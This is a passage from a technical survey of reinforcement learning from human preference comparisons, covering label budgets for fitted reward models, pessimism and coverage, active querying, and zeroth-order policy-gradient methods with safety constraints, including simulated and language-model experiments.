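provided that the fit considers only weights whose predicted differences stay within the possible range.

With 20 features and returns in [0, 2], reaching a typical error of 0.1 on the labelled pairs requires about 45,000 labels. A 95% guarantee requires about 94,000.

The bound combines two worst cases that can't occur on the same pair, since votes are noisiest when a pair is even and the curvature is lowest when it is lopsided. With many labels, the mean squared error approaches $4k/n$ if all pairs are nearly even, and is at most $Lk/n$ for any set of pairs. An error of 0.1 takes between 8,000 and 19,000 labels, depending on the pairs.

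The exponential growth in $L$ therefore returns, although no step inverts a vote share. For an error of 5% of the largest return:

| Largest return $B$ | $L$ | Labels, from the bound | Labels, if pairs are nearly even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 52,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 45,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 1.8 million | 1,300 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 9.7 billion | 320 |

The last column falls because the permitted error grows with the returns. As on the direct route, the bound is loosest when most pairs differ by far less than the range allows.

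Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of similar reward, because the error in an estimated difference grows as votes approach unanimity. They also prove that comparing responses to different prompts improves the labels, because the rewards then differ more and evaluators agree with the true ranking more often. These two results seem to conflict, but for a linear model we can calculate the best compromise. If a pair differs by $x$ along one feature direction, its label provides information about that direction's weight in proportion to $x^2\sigma'(x)$. This is largest at a difference of about 2.4, where 92% of evaluators agree with the true ranking. A difference of 2 provides seven times as much information as a difference of 0.5, while a difference of 10 provides about a hundredth of the maximum.

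Evaluators can also rank several responses at once. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting a ranking into separate pairs, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT language model, leads to the right weights, but using the probability of the whole ranking is more accurate when there are many labels. In their simulations, this advantage was greater for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

### What more labels buy

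Designers often test a reward model by how often it picks the winner in held-out votes, but this measure can hide most of the improvement from extra labels. The table assumes 20 features and normally distributed return differences with a variance of 0.5, as in the earlier budgets, and uses large-sample approximations.

| Labels | Typical error in a return difference | Pairs ranked correctly | Agreement with held-back votes |
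|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.42 | 83% | 61.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.21 | 91% | 62.5% |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 95% | 63.0% |
| 32,000 | 0.05 | 98% | 63.1% |

Even a perfect reward model would agree with only about 63% of the votes, because evaluators often prefer the worse of two similar trajectories. Going from 500 to 32,000 labels reduces the error in the return difference by a factor of eight but raises agreement by only two percentage points. A test on 1,000 votes has a margin of error of three points, so it could miss the improvement. The error in the return difference matters most for a policy gradient, because the size of the update depends on the size of the advantage.

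Reward models for language models are usually neural networks, which don't need the reward to be linear in known features but have much weaker guarantees than linear models. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted reward differences approach the true ones over most of the feature space, at a rate that depends on the number of input features and the smoothness of the true reward. With 20 inputs, a smoothness constant of 2 and a regularity constant of 1, their rate implies that halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a linear model. Because the rate covers every reward function of that smoothness, a network may learn a simple reward from far fewer labels.

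### From rewards to advantages

Once the designer has fitted the weights, they can estimate an advantage as they would with visible rewards, without collecting more votes. The estimate contains the usual noise from the trajectories, plus an error from the fitted weights $\hat w$. Let $x$ be the expected feature difference between trajectories that start with action $a$ in state $s$ and trajectories that follow the policy from $s$. The true advantage is $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the true weights, so the fitted weights contribute an error of $(\hat w - w)\cdot x$.

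Suppose the labelled pairs come from the current policy, in equal numbers for each of the 40 state–action pairs. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the mean squared error over the 40 advantages is no larger than that on the labelled pairs. About 45,000 labels therefore keep the typical error in an advantage below 0.1, apart from trajectory noise.

One advantage estimate could still be much less accurate than the rest. Each contributes only a fortieth of the weight in the mean squared error, so a single error could be $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ times as large as the typical one. Guaranteeing all 40 with 95% confidence takes up to 40 times as many labels, or 3.8 million. The strict guarantee on the direct route took 79 million judgements for each policy update.

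After an update, the labelled pairs no longer come from the current policy, and the bound needs a factor for coverage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|(\hat w - w)\cdot x| \;\le\; \|\hat w - w\|_\Sigma \; c(x), \qquad c(x) = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}.$$

The coverage factor $c(x)$ is small when many labelled pairs differ in the direction of $x$. If pairs with an average feature difference of $x$ make up a share $q$ of the labels, $c(x)$ is at most $1/\sqrt q$. If a behaviour appears in one labelled pair in a thousand, the factor can be as high as 32. A typical error of 0.1 on the labelled pairs then allows an error of 3.2 for that behaviour, which is more than any possible return. If no labelled pair differs in some feature that affects $x$, the factor is infinite.

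The value function always has this problem, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues solve it by subtracting the features of a reference behaviour. In their example, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the first weight, so the coverage factor for either action's reward is infinite. But the difference between their features, (0, 1), has a coverage factor of 1. The designer can therefore estimate how much better a policy is than some behaviour that is common in the data, but not the policy's value itself.

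### A reward function of the wrong form

The bound assumes that some choice of weights gives the true reward. If none does, the fitted reward approaches an incorrect one as the number of labels grows.

In the example of the action that succeeds in 22% of runs, the fit gave the right advantage because a feature recorded success. If the features record only which action the policy took, the fit has just one kind of pair, with a win rate of 49.6%, and the estimated advantage is −0.016. This has the wrong sign, as did the direct route's estimate with one vote per pair, and more labels would make the designer more confident in that sign.

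One remedy is a more flexible reward function. In the running example, a separate feature for each of the 40 state–action pairs can represent any reward $r(s,a)$, but requires roughly twice as many labels as 20 features. Larger tasks have too many states to give every pair its own feature, and using neural networks instead leaves some error. Du and colleagues' guarantee for two-layer networks includes an approximation error that falls as $m^{-1/16}$, where $m$ is the width of the network. Halving that term requires a network 65,536 times as wide, so the theorem is of little help in choosing a network.

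Evaluators may also judge something that no sum of per-step rewards can express, such as whether a story has a satisfying ending. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) notes that one of its algorithms also works with rewards for whole trajectories. However, nobody knows an efficient way to find the best policy for such rewards in general, even when there are few states.

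The designer can test whether the reward model has the wrong form by grouping held-out votes by a variable that the features omit. In the example, the faulty model predicts a win rate of 49.6% for every pair, but the win rate in the votes is 83% after a success and 40% after a failure. This test works only if the designer thinks to group the votes by success.

### When the policy leaves the labelled region

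Even when the reward model has the right form, a policy trained on it tends to move towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. These overestimates are most likely where there are few labels.

Suppose three actions have returns of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6. Thousands of labels compare the first action with the second, but only one compares the third with the second. That label favours the third action with probability 0.4. If it does, maximum likelihood correctly estimates the first action's return as 0.5 above the second's, but it estimates the third's as 2 above the second's, the most the range allows. The policy that maximises the fitted reward then takes the third action, whose true return is 0.9 below the first's. The average loss over both possible outcomes of that label is 0.36, and more labels on the first two actions can't reduce it.

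Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of labels. They construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. They simulated this problem with between 10 and 500 labels, running 100 repetitions at each size. The error on the labelled pairs shrank as expected, but the policy remained poor. They connect the result to a 2022 observation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that when a policy trains against a learned reward, its true reward first rises and then falls.

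The algorithm addresses this with pessimism. It subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated advantage over the reference behaviour and chooses the policy with the highest result. The penalty is the policy's coverage factor multiplied by the error bound for the weights.

With three actions and the second as the reference, a 95% error bound gives the third action a penalty of about 17, so the algorithm never chooses it. The first action's penalty is about $17/\sqrt n$ after $n$ labels, which drops below its estimated advantage of 0.5 at roughly 1,200 labels. Until then the algorithm chooses the second action, although the first is better.

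To see why pessimism works, suppose that the error bound holds. Every policy's true value is then at least its score, and its score is at least its true value minus twice the penalty. Since the chosen policy has the highest score, its shortfall is at most twice the penalty of the optimal policy:

$$V^*(\rho) - V^{\hat\pi}(\rho) \;\le\; 2\,C\,L\,\sqrt{\frac{k+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\, c(x_{\pi^*}),$$

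where $x_{\pi^*}$ is the expected feature difference between the optimal policy and the reference. The labels only need to cover the optimal policy, and can leave bad policies uncovered. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on $k$, $n$ and the coverage factor by more than a constant. Their lower bound doesn't contain $L$, so it does not show that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

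The penalty is hard to compute for a neural network, so Zhu and colleagues suggest approximate methods from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed dataset. They also argue that their analysis justifies the common practice in language-model training of penalising a policy for moving away from the original model. This keeps the policy near the labelled responses, but it is a crude form of pessimism because it discourages even changes that the labels strongly support. It also can't help if the optimal policy lies far from the data.

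### Labelling the right pairs

The other remedy for poor coverage is to collect labels where the policy will need them. One way is to plan all the comparisons in advance. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. Explore the environment without any labels until the transition probabilities are accurate enough.
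2. Use them to find the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier choices don't cover, and repeat this once for each planned label.
3. Run each pair of policies once, and ask for one judgement on each resulting pair of trajectories.
4. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood, and pick the policy with the highest fitted return.

They assume a linear reward with known features and Bradley–Terry evaluators. For a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, and leaving out logarithms, trajectory length and the scale of the features and weights, the algorithm needs

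$$\text{labels} \sim \frac{L^2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{trajectory pairs} \sim \frac{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|\,k + L^2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of labels depends on the complexity of the reward, while the numbers of states and actions affect only the number of trajectories. In the running example, $L^2k^2$ is about 36,000 and $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|k$ is 8,000, so the label term is larger. With 1,000 states instead of 10, the trajectory term rises to 80 million and the label term stays the same. This matters when trajectories are easy to simulate. Evaluators can also answer all the questions in parallel, because no question depends on an earlier answer.

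These expressions are useful for comparing how the totals grow, but they don't give the actual numbers of trajectories and labels needed. The full formula for the labels also contains at least the fifth power of the trajectory length. Zhan and colleagues print a constant that would be 56.6 here, but their own definition gives 9.52. Wu and Sun also object that Step 2 has to search over all pairs of policies, and that it is unclear how to do this efficiently even in small problems.

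Zhan and colleagues also describe a method that keeps $L$ from growing exponentially with the range of returns. Evaluators compare two actions in the same state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, so only the range of the optimal policy's advantages matters. If returns can reach 10 but these advantages never exceed 2.5 in absolute value, $L$ falls from 22,000 to 14. But evaluators must know what optimal behaviour would achieve. The method also estimates the optimal policy's advantages, whereas a policy gradient needs those of the current policy.

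Du and colleagues combine reward fitting with policy gradient training and collect fresh labels as the policy changes. Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase it does the following:

1. It updates a record of the states and actions that all its policies so far have visited.
2. It runs trajectories from these policies, pairs each with a trajectory from a fixed baseline policy, and asks for one judgement per pair.
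3. It refits the reward weights to the new labels.
4. It makes $T$ natural policy gradient updates with the fitted reward, adding a bonus for rarely visited actions.

All $T$ updates in a phase use the same labels, which is the main saving over the direct route. With the paper's experimental settings, 30 phases of 2,500 labels each require 75,000 labels in total. By the paper's formula, training takes 7.7 million trajectories with 50 updates per phase and 30 million with 200, so the number of labels is 1% and 0.25% of the number of trajectories, respectively.

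Du and colleagues conclude that labels need only be about $1/T$ of the samples, because the error from labels and the error from estimating values fall at the same rate. This compares only the rates, and in their bound the number of labels needed for a given error also grows as $L^2$, so the fraction could be much larger when returns have a wide range. Both errors fall only as the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error from labels takes 16 times as many labels. The guarantee also assumes a linear reward, a baseline policy whose trajectories differ enough from the others, and a value estimate that is accurate on the states an optimal policy visits.

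Reusing labels also has a statistical drawback. On the direct route, each update has new random errors, which partly cancel over many updates. An error in a fitted reward, however, pushes the policy in the same direction at every update until the next refit.

Wu and Sun's algorithm decides whether to request a label for each pair of trajectories. In each round, it runs the current policy and the previous round's policy once each. It then draws random reward weights from a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with higher variance in directions that the labels cover poorly. It asks an evaluator to compare the two trajectories if the estimates of their difference in return from two draws differ, on average, by more than a threshold.

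In the running example with 8,000 labels on nearly even pairs, an ordinary labelled pair has a coverage factor of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. If the spread of the draws matches the standard error of the weights, two draws differ on such a pair by 0.11 on average, and on a pair with a coverage factor of 20 by 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, evaluators would judge only the second pair. Two trajectories with equal returns don't trigger a question merely because evaluators would split evenly on them, since another vote adds little if the model already predicts the tie with confidence.

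A smaller threshold reduces regret, which Wu and Sun define as the total shortfall over all rounds, but requires more questions. If the threshold shrinks as $T^{-\beta}$ over $T$ rounds, with $\beta$ at most 1/2, regret grows as $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of questions as $T^{2\beta}$. With $\beta = 1/4$, the average shortfall per round decreases as $T^{-1/4}$, with only about $\sqrt T$ questions. An existing lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in terms of $T$.

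The other factors in the guarantee are very large. The bound on the number of questions grows as $k^4L^2$ divided by the square of the threshold. With 20 features and a threshold of 0.1, the bound is more than a billion, so the theorem guarantees a saving only if training lasts for more than a billion rounds. The rule may still save many labels in practice.

Active querying also has two weaknesses that the theory rules out by assumption. First, the pairs on which reward models disagree can be hard for people to judge, as Hejna and Sadigh found with clips that looked identical. Second, the draws all come from the same family of reward functions. If the features record only which action the policy took, every draw eventually rates the occasionally successful action as slightly worse, and the algorithm stops querying people about it.

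## Estimating the gradient directly from comparisons of two policies

A policy gradient method needs only the direction in which to move the policy's parameters. Zhang and Ying estimate this direction without fitting a reward model or estimating advantages. They shift the parameters slightly at random, ask evaluators whether the shifted policy behaves better, and move the parameters accordingly. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use values of the function to be maximised but not its derivatives. Their method works for any policy with adjustable parameters and doesn't need a simulator that can start in any chosen state. But it needs many more comparisons than the advantage estimator, and the number grows with the number of parameters.

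### The method

Let $\theta$ be the list of the policy's $d$ parameters. At each update, the algorithm, called ZPG, does the following:

1. It draws a direction $v$ at random from all vectors of length 1.
2. It makes a copy of the policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small step.
3. It runs $N$ trajectories with each of the two policies and pairs them up.
4. It asks $M$ evaluators about each pair and applies the inverse link to their vote share, which gives an estimated return difference $\hat x_n$.
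5. It averages these estimates, multiplies by $d/\mu$, and moves the parameters along $v$:

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \hat x_n\right) v, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat g.$$

The average in the brackets estimates $V(\theta + \mu v) - V(\theta)$, the difference in value between the two policies. For a small step, this difference is close to $\mu\, g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the true gradient, so $\hat g$ is close to $d\,(g \cdot v)\,v$. The average of $(g\cdot v)\,v$ over all directions is $g/d$, because the squared component of a random unit vector along any axis averages $1/d$. The factor $d$ cancels this $1/d$, so $\hat g$ is close to $g$ on average.

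A single estimate is usually far from the true gradient when there are many parameters. In the running example, suppose there is one parameter for each of the 40 state–action pairs, the policy picks all actions equally often and spends equal time in every state, and the four actions in each state have advantages of +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. Every component of the gradient is a quarter of the corresponding advantage, and the gradient's length is 0.19. Even with the exact value of $g \cdot v$, the estimate would typically have a length of 1.2 and point almost at right angles to the gradient. These errors cancel only over many updates, so the learning rate $\alpha$ has to be small, in proportion to $1/d$.

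### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and Ying assume that the value function is smooth and that the slope of the inverse link is bounded. After $T$ updates, they pick one of the policies from the run at random, with parameters $\theta_R$, and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla V(\theta_R)\|^2 = O\left(\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\ln M}}{\sqrt M} + \frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

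The term in $T$ would remain even if the algorithm could observe values exactly, and it matches the best known rate for zeroth-order methods. The other two terms come from the votes and from the randomness of the trajectories. The theorem requires $M$ to be at least of order $H^2$, and $\mu^2$ to be of order $1/\sqrt M$ or $H/\sqrt{dN}$, whichever is larger.

The bound is uninformative for practical budgets. With 40 parameters, reducing the vote term to 0.01 takes about 700 billion votes per pair, even if every hidden constant, including the slope $L$, is 1.

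The theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, but a bad policy can also have a small gradient. Suppose the four actions in every state have values 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and the policy takes one of the worst actions 99% of the time. It earns 0.3 less than the best action, but it tries that action so rarely that the squared gradient, summed over all ten states, is only about 0.00003. Zhang and Ying expect convergence to the best policy only under further conditions, for example that the squared gradient is at least proportional to the shortfall. They acknowledge that such conditions are often questionable in practice.

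Liu and colleagues do prove convergence to the best policy for a related algorithm, ZPGPD-HF. It handles a safety constraint by maximising

$$V_r(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(V_g(\theta) - b\big),$$

where $V_r$ measures helpfulness, $V_g$ harmlessness and $b$ the required level of harmlessness. Evaluators compare trajectories from the current and the shifted policy on both qualities, which gives a zeroth-order gradient for each. The weight $\lambda$ rises when absolute judgements suggest that the policy is violating the constraint and falls when it has room to spare. The proof relies on policies that can represent any choice of action probabilities, and on the existence of a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. Because $\lambda$ reacts only after a violation, individual policies during training can be unsafe.

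### How far to shift the parameters

If an algorithm can observe values exactly, a very small $\mu$ is best, because the value function is nearly linear over a short distance. If it has only votes, a small $\mu$ makes the two policies hard to tell apart, and the factor $d/\mu$ magnifies any error in the estimated difference.

Let $\Gamma$ be the largest curvature of the value function. The value difference then departs from $\mu\,g\cdot v$ by at most $\Gamma\mu^2/2$. Let $\beta$ be the largest bias of an inverted vote, which is $L_2/(8M)$ with the tangent extension. Multiplying both by $d/\mu$ gives the bound that Chen and colleagues use:

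$$\text{bias of } \hat g \;\le\; \frac{d\,\Gamma\mu}{2} + \frac{d\,\beta}{\mu}.$$

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $\mu = \sqrt{2\beta/\Gamma}$, where it comes to $d\sqrt{2\beta\Gamma}$.

The curvature is hard to know in advance. The general formula of Chen and colleagues gives a curvature of 50 for the running example and 111 for their synthetic problem, but the largest curvature they measured there was at most 0.1. With $\Gamma = 0.1$ and $d = 40$, the 173 votes per pair that were enough for advantages ($\beta = 0.05$) give a bias bound of 4, about 20 times the length of the gradient. Reducing the bound to 0.1, half the gradient's length, takes about 276,000 votes per pair and a step of 0.025.

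Both terms can be tightened. By an identity in Zhang and Ying's proof, the expected zeroth-order estimate without vote errors is the average of the true gradient over all points within a distance $\mu$ of $\theta$. Each of these gradients differs from $g$ by at most $\Gamma\mu$, so the smoothing error is also at most $\Gamma\mu$, without the factor $d/2$. The vote error multiplies a random direction, whose component along any fixed axis has an average size of only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. This reduces the factor $d/\mu$ to about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}/\mu$, or $5.1/\mu$ for 40 parameters. With these tighter bounds, the best step is 0.5, and about 1,750 votes per pair are enough for a bias of 0.1.

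| Step $\mu$ | Bias bound, published form, 276,000 votes | Bias bound, tightened, 1,750 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.26 | 5.0 |
| 0.025 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.21 |

With the tightened bounds, the number of judgements needed per update also grows more slowly with the number of parameters, $d$. In the analysis of Chen and colleagues, the number of pairs per update grows as $d^3$ and the number of votes per pair as $d^2$. Repeating their calculation with the tightened bounds gives $d^2$ for the pairs and $\sqrt d$ for the votes.

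Even the tightened vote term is too large for very small steps. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the two policies become identical, so the average vote error no longer depends on the direction of the shift. A constant error multiplied by random directions averages to zero, so the bias from votes doesn't grow without limit as the step shrinks. No published bound reflects this.

The gradient estimate also multiplies truncation error by $d/\mu$. In the running example, stopping trajectories after 80 steps changes a value difference by at most 0.0004, but the bound on the gradient error is 0.035 when $\mu = 0.5$ and 0.7 when $\mu = 0.025$. Chen and colleagues avoid this multiplication by treating the truncated value itself as a smooth function. Its gradient differs from the full gradient by at most 0.006 in this example, whatever the value of $\mu$.

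### Using the same random seed for both policies

The estimator multiplies random noise by the full factor $d/\mu$. In the running example, the difference in return between two independent runs has a variance of 0.5, even if the two policies are identical. With 40 parameters and a step of 0.5, multiplying by $(d/\mu)^2 = 6{,}400$ gives a variance of 3,200. One pair's estimate has a typical length of 57, compared with 0.19 for the gradient. Reducing the noise to 0.1 takes 320,000 pairs per update, even if the votes add no noise. The advantage estimator achieves the same accuracy with 5,000 pairs.

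Chen and colleagues reduce this noise by running both policies on the same random numbers. At each step, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick an action for each policy. Suppose the original policy gives each of four actions a probability of 0.25, and the shifted policy gives them 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The first policy switches from one action to the next at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the second at 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76. The two policies therefore pick different actions only if the number falls into one of three gaps of width 0.01, which happens 3% of the time. A second shared random number determines the next state, so the trajectories stay identical until the first step at which the actions differ.

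The chance that the trajectories ever differ is at most $H|\mathcal A|M_g\mu$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $M_g$ is the largest length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. If they don't differ, the return difference is zero. The mean square of the return difference is therefore at most $B^2 H|\mathcal A|M_g\mu$. This bound shrinks with the step, whereas the mean square for independent runs doesn't.

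For the running example with 80 steps, this bound is $452\mu$ times the largest possible squared difference, so it promises nothing unless $\mu$ is below about 0.002. The typical saving is much better. Near the uniform policy, a random shift of length 0.5 changes the action in about 4% of steps, and discounting makes late differences unimportant. If the two runs behave independently once they have parted, the number of pairs needed to reduce the noise to 0.1, leaving out vote noise, is roughly:

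| Step $\mu$ | Pairs, independent runs | Pairs, shared seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 320,000 | 61,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 million | 350,000 |
| 0.025 | 128 million | 1.4 million |

A larger step still needs fewer samples, but sharing seeds greatly reduces the number needed for a small step. This matters most when safety requires small steps, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, who don't allow even the shifted policies to violate a constraint.

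A shared seed doesn't reduce the noise from the votes. When a panel of $M$ evaluators compares two nearly equal trajectories, its votes add a variance of about $4/M$, which is also multiplied by $(d/\mu)^2$. With a shared seed and a step of 0.5, the votes add as much noise as the trajectories when panels have about 40 members. With a step of 0.025, they still add as much when panels have 700 members.

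If the two trajectories are identical, the return difference is zero and nobody needs to judge them, but the algorithm as written still collects votes on every pair. With a step of 0.025, about 84% of pairs in the running example would be identical, so skipping them would avoid most of the judgements and remove the noise those votes add.

Sharing seeds requires control over all the randomness. This is easy in most simulators and with a language model, where the designer samples two responses with the same seed, but it isn't possible for a physical robot in a changing wind.

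### A separate direction for each pair

In Zhang and Ying's method, all $N$ pairs in an update share one direction. Adding pairs makes the estimated slope along that direction more accurate but provides no information about the other 39 dimensions. In the running example with independent runs and a step of 0.5, the error from using only one direction exceeds the trajectory noise above about 2,200 pairs, so further pairs help little unless the direction changes.

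Chen and colleagues draw a new direction for every pair:

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \hat x_n\, v_n.$$

This is an average of independent vectors, so its random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. With a single direction, some of the error remains however large $N$ is. That is acceptable if only the average progress over many updates matters, but their algorithm has to keep every step safe.

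The drawback is that every pair needs its own altered copy of the policy. That is easy when only a few parameters change, but awkward for a large network, where running many inputs through the same weights is much more efficient.

### Splitting the parameters into groups

Another way to deal with many parameters is to shift only some of them at a time. Zhang and Ying's second algorithm, ZBCPG, moves each parameter in a random group up or down by the same amount. It has the same convergence bound as ZPG but needs less memory, and several machines can test different groups at once.

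One experiment in the paper split 100 parameters into up to 25 blocks and divided a simulated panel of 1,000 evaluators among the blocks. With more blocks, the policy improved faster at first but ended up worse. The paper attributes this to the smaller panels, which have more bias.

*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks of agents, such as traffic lights at neighbouring intersections. All the agents shift their parameters at the same time. For each agent, evaluators compare only what happened in its neighbourhood under the old and the shifted policies, and the agent uses the result to adjust its own parameters. Agents don't need to share rewards or value estimates.

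Restricting the comparison to an agent's neighbourhood can reduce the noise considerably. If 100 agents have independent returns with equal variance, the total return of a neighbourhood of five has a twentieth of the variance of the whole network's. However, evaluators must answer a separate question for each agent, and the comparison misses any effect outside the neighbourhood. Dai and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes small after a number of samples that grows polynomially, and they test the algorithm in simulated grid and predator–prey environments.

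### Tests with simulated evaluators

Zhang and Ying tested their algorithms in a five-by-five grid where some squares carry positive or negative rewards. An agent moves for 20 steps, and each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. The policy has 100 parameters. Training took 1,000 updates with 1,000 pairs each and 1,000 votes per pair, for a total of a billion judgements, all generated by a formula rather than by people.

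The final policies earned the following average returns. PPO is a standard policy gradient algorithm, used here with a fitted reward model. DPO keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and online DPO replaces that reference with the current policy as training proceeds. The Weibull link function is asymmetric, so the order in which evaluators see the trajectories matters.

| Method | Bradley–Terry, 1,000 votes | Weibull, 1,000 votes | Weibull, 100 votes |
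|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

With Bradley–Terry votes, the lead over the reward model is small relative to the reported margins of about ±0.09. The margins come from repeated evaluations of the policies and don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The reward model was also trained on half as many judgements. In the Weibull tests, the zeroth-order algorithms used the correct link function while the other methods assumed Bradley–Terry. DPO did badly partly because its formula assumes actions have predictable results, which isn't true in this grid.

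Reducing the panel from 1,000 to 100 evaluators did not consistently change the final return, even though the theorem calls for panels of order $H^2 = 400$. However, the return fluctuated more during training.

Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, with ZPGPD-HF on a synthetic problem with 6 states, 3 actions, 18 parameters and three safety constraints. They ran the comparison over 2,000 updates and ten random seeds. Both algorithms used a separate direction for each pair, but only ZO-LBPG used shared seeds. Both started from a uniform policy with a value of 3.87, and the best safe policy has a value of 5.31.

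| Algorithm | Pairs per update | Votes per pair | Shared seed | Final shortfall | Unsafe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 1,024 | 64 | yes | 0.58 | 0% |
| ZO-LBPG | 1,024 | 64 | no | 0.65 | 0% |
| ZO-LBPG | 2,048 | 64 | yes | 0.48 | 0% |
| ZO-LBPG | 256 | 8 | yes | 0.93 | 0% |
| ZPGPD-HF | 1,024 | 64 | no | 0.08 | 66.6% |
| ZPGPD-HF | 1,024 | 64 | yes | 0.08 | 64.1% |
| ZPGPD-HF | 256 | 8 | no | 0.18 | 68.9% |

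The shared seed helped ZO-LBPG, but slightly less than doubling the number of pairs did. The shared seed made no difference to the final shortfall of ZPGPD-HF, whose policies kept crossing the safety boundary because $\lambda$ reacted too late.

Including absolute judgements, ZO-LBPG used about 1.3 billion simulated judgements with 64 votes per pair and 41 million with 8, the setting with the fewest judgements. With 32 times fewer judgements, the shortfall rose from 0.58 to 0.93, and the policies stayed safe. This success depended partly on knowing the hidden rewards, which a real designer wouldn't. Chen and colleagues needed them to set the curvature to five times the largest value measured along the runs. They also replaced the theoretical error bounds with widths based on the observed variation, so the safety proof does not strictly cover the experiment.

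### The language-model test and its eight parameters

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with about 3 billion parameters. They froze the model and adjusted only eight added parameters. The preference judgements came from 256 simulated evaluators instead of people. Two other language models scored each response for helpfulness and harm, and these scores determined the evaluators' voting probabilities.

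In 300 updates of 512 pairs each, ZO-LBPG raised average helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 5, and all its policies stayed within the safety limit by the experiment's estimates. ZPGPD-HF reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were unsafe. One run of ZO-LBPG used 157 million simulated judgements to set eight numbers, according to the algorithm's counts.

The choice of the eight parameters also relied on existing labels. The parameters shift the model's internal activations at four places, along directions that separate safe from unsafe responses and more helpful from less helpful ones. Chen and colleagues computed these directions from 512 labelled pairs of responses before training. When they took directions from the model's own weights, almost every response changed, but helpfulness and harmlessness hardly did. The experiment therefore shows that votes can be used to tune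 a few well-chosen parameters, but not that they can be used to find such parameters in a large model.

For a fixed step and a fixed variance of the return difference, the number of pairs per update grows as $d^2$. A small adapter with a million parameters would then need about 8 trillion pairs per update instead of 512. This estimate is probably too high, because a step of fixed length changes each parameter less when there are more of them, so the step could be longer. If the step can grow as $\sqrt d$, the number of pairs grows only in proportion to $d$, and the adapter would still need 64 million pairs per update.

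Zhang and Ying point out that other researchers have fine-tuned language models with zeroth-order methods, but for losses that a computer can calculate directly, so no human votes were needed. They suggest replacing people with AI judges. This would make each vote cheaper but wouldn't provide large panels of independent judges.

The dependence on $d$ comes from ignoring something the designer usually knows, which is how each parameter changes the probabilities of actions. A policy gradient can use this knowledge without a reward model. Run two independent trajectories with the same policy from the same starting state, and let $S(\tau)$ be the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ along a trajectory. Then

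$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_0)\big)\big(S(\tau_1)-S(\tau_0)\big)\right] = \nabla_\theta V(\theta),$$

because each trajectory's $S$ averages to zero and is independent of the other's return. Replacing the return difference with its inverse-link estimate gives an estimated gradient without any shift in the parameters, so the factor $d/\mu$ disappears.

In the running example with 80 steps and a uniform policy, each pair contributes a noise variance of about 15, compared with 3,200 for independent zeroth-order pairs with a perturbation step of 0.5. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1 therefore takes about 1,500 pairs instead of 320,000. The inverse link has the same bias as before, so each pair still needs a panel. A zeroth-order method is better only when the designer can't compute the policy's derivatives or when computing them takes too much memory.

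## How estimation error changes the policy update

Errors in estimated advantages and gradients affect performance only by changing the policy. A small error can cause a large drop in return, because the policy may repeat the resulting mistake at every step of a trajectory. The drop also depends on whether the error recurs at every update and how far each update moves the policy.

### From advantage error to lost value

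The performance difference lemma, which Liu and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), expresses the difference in value between two policies through the advantages of one of them. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

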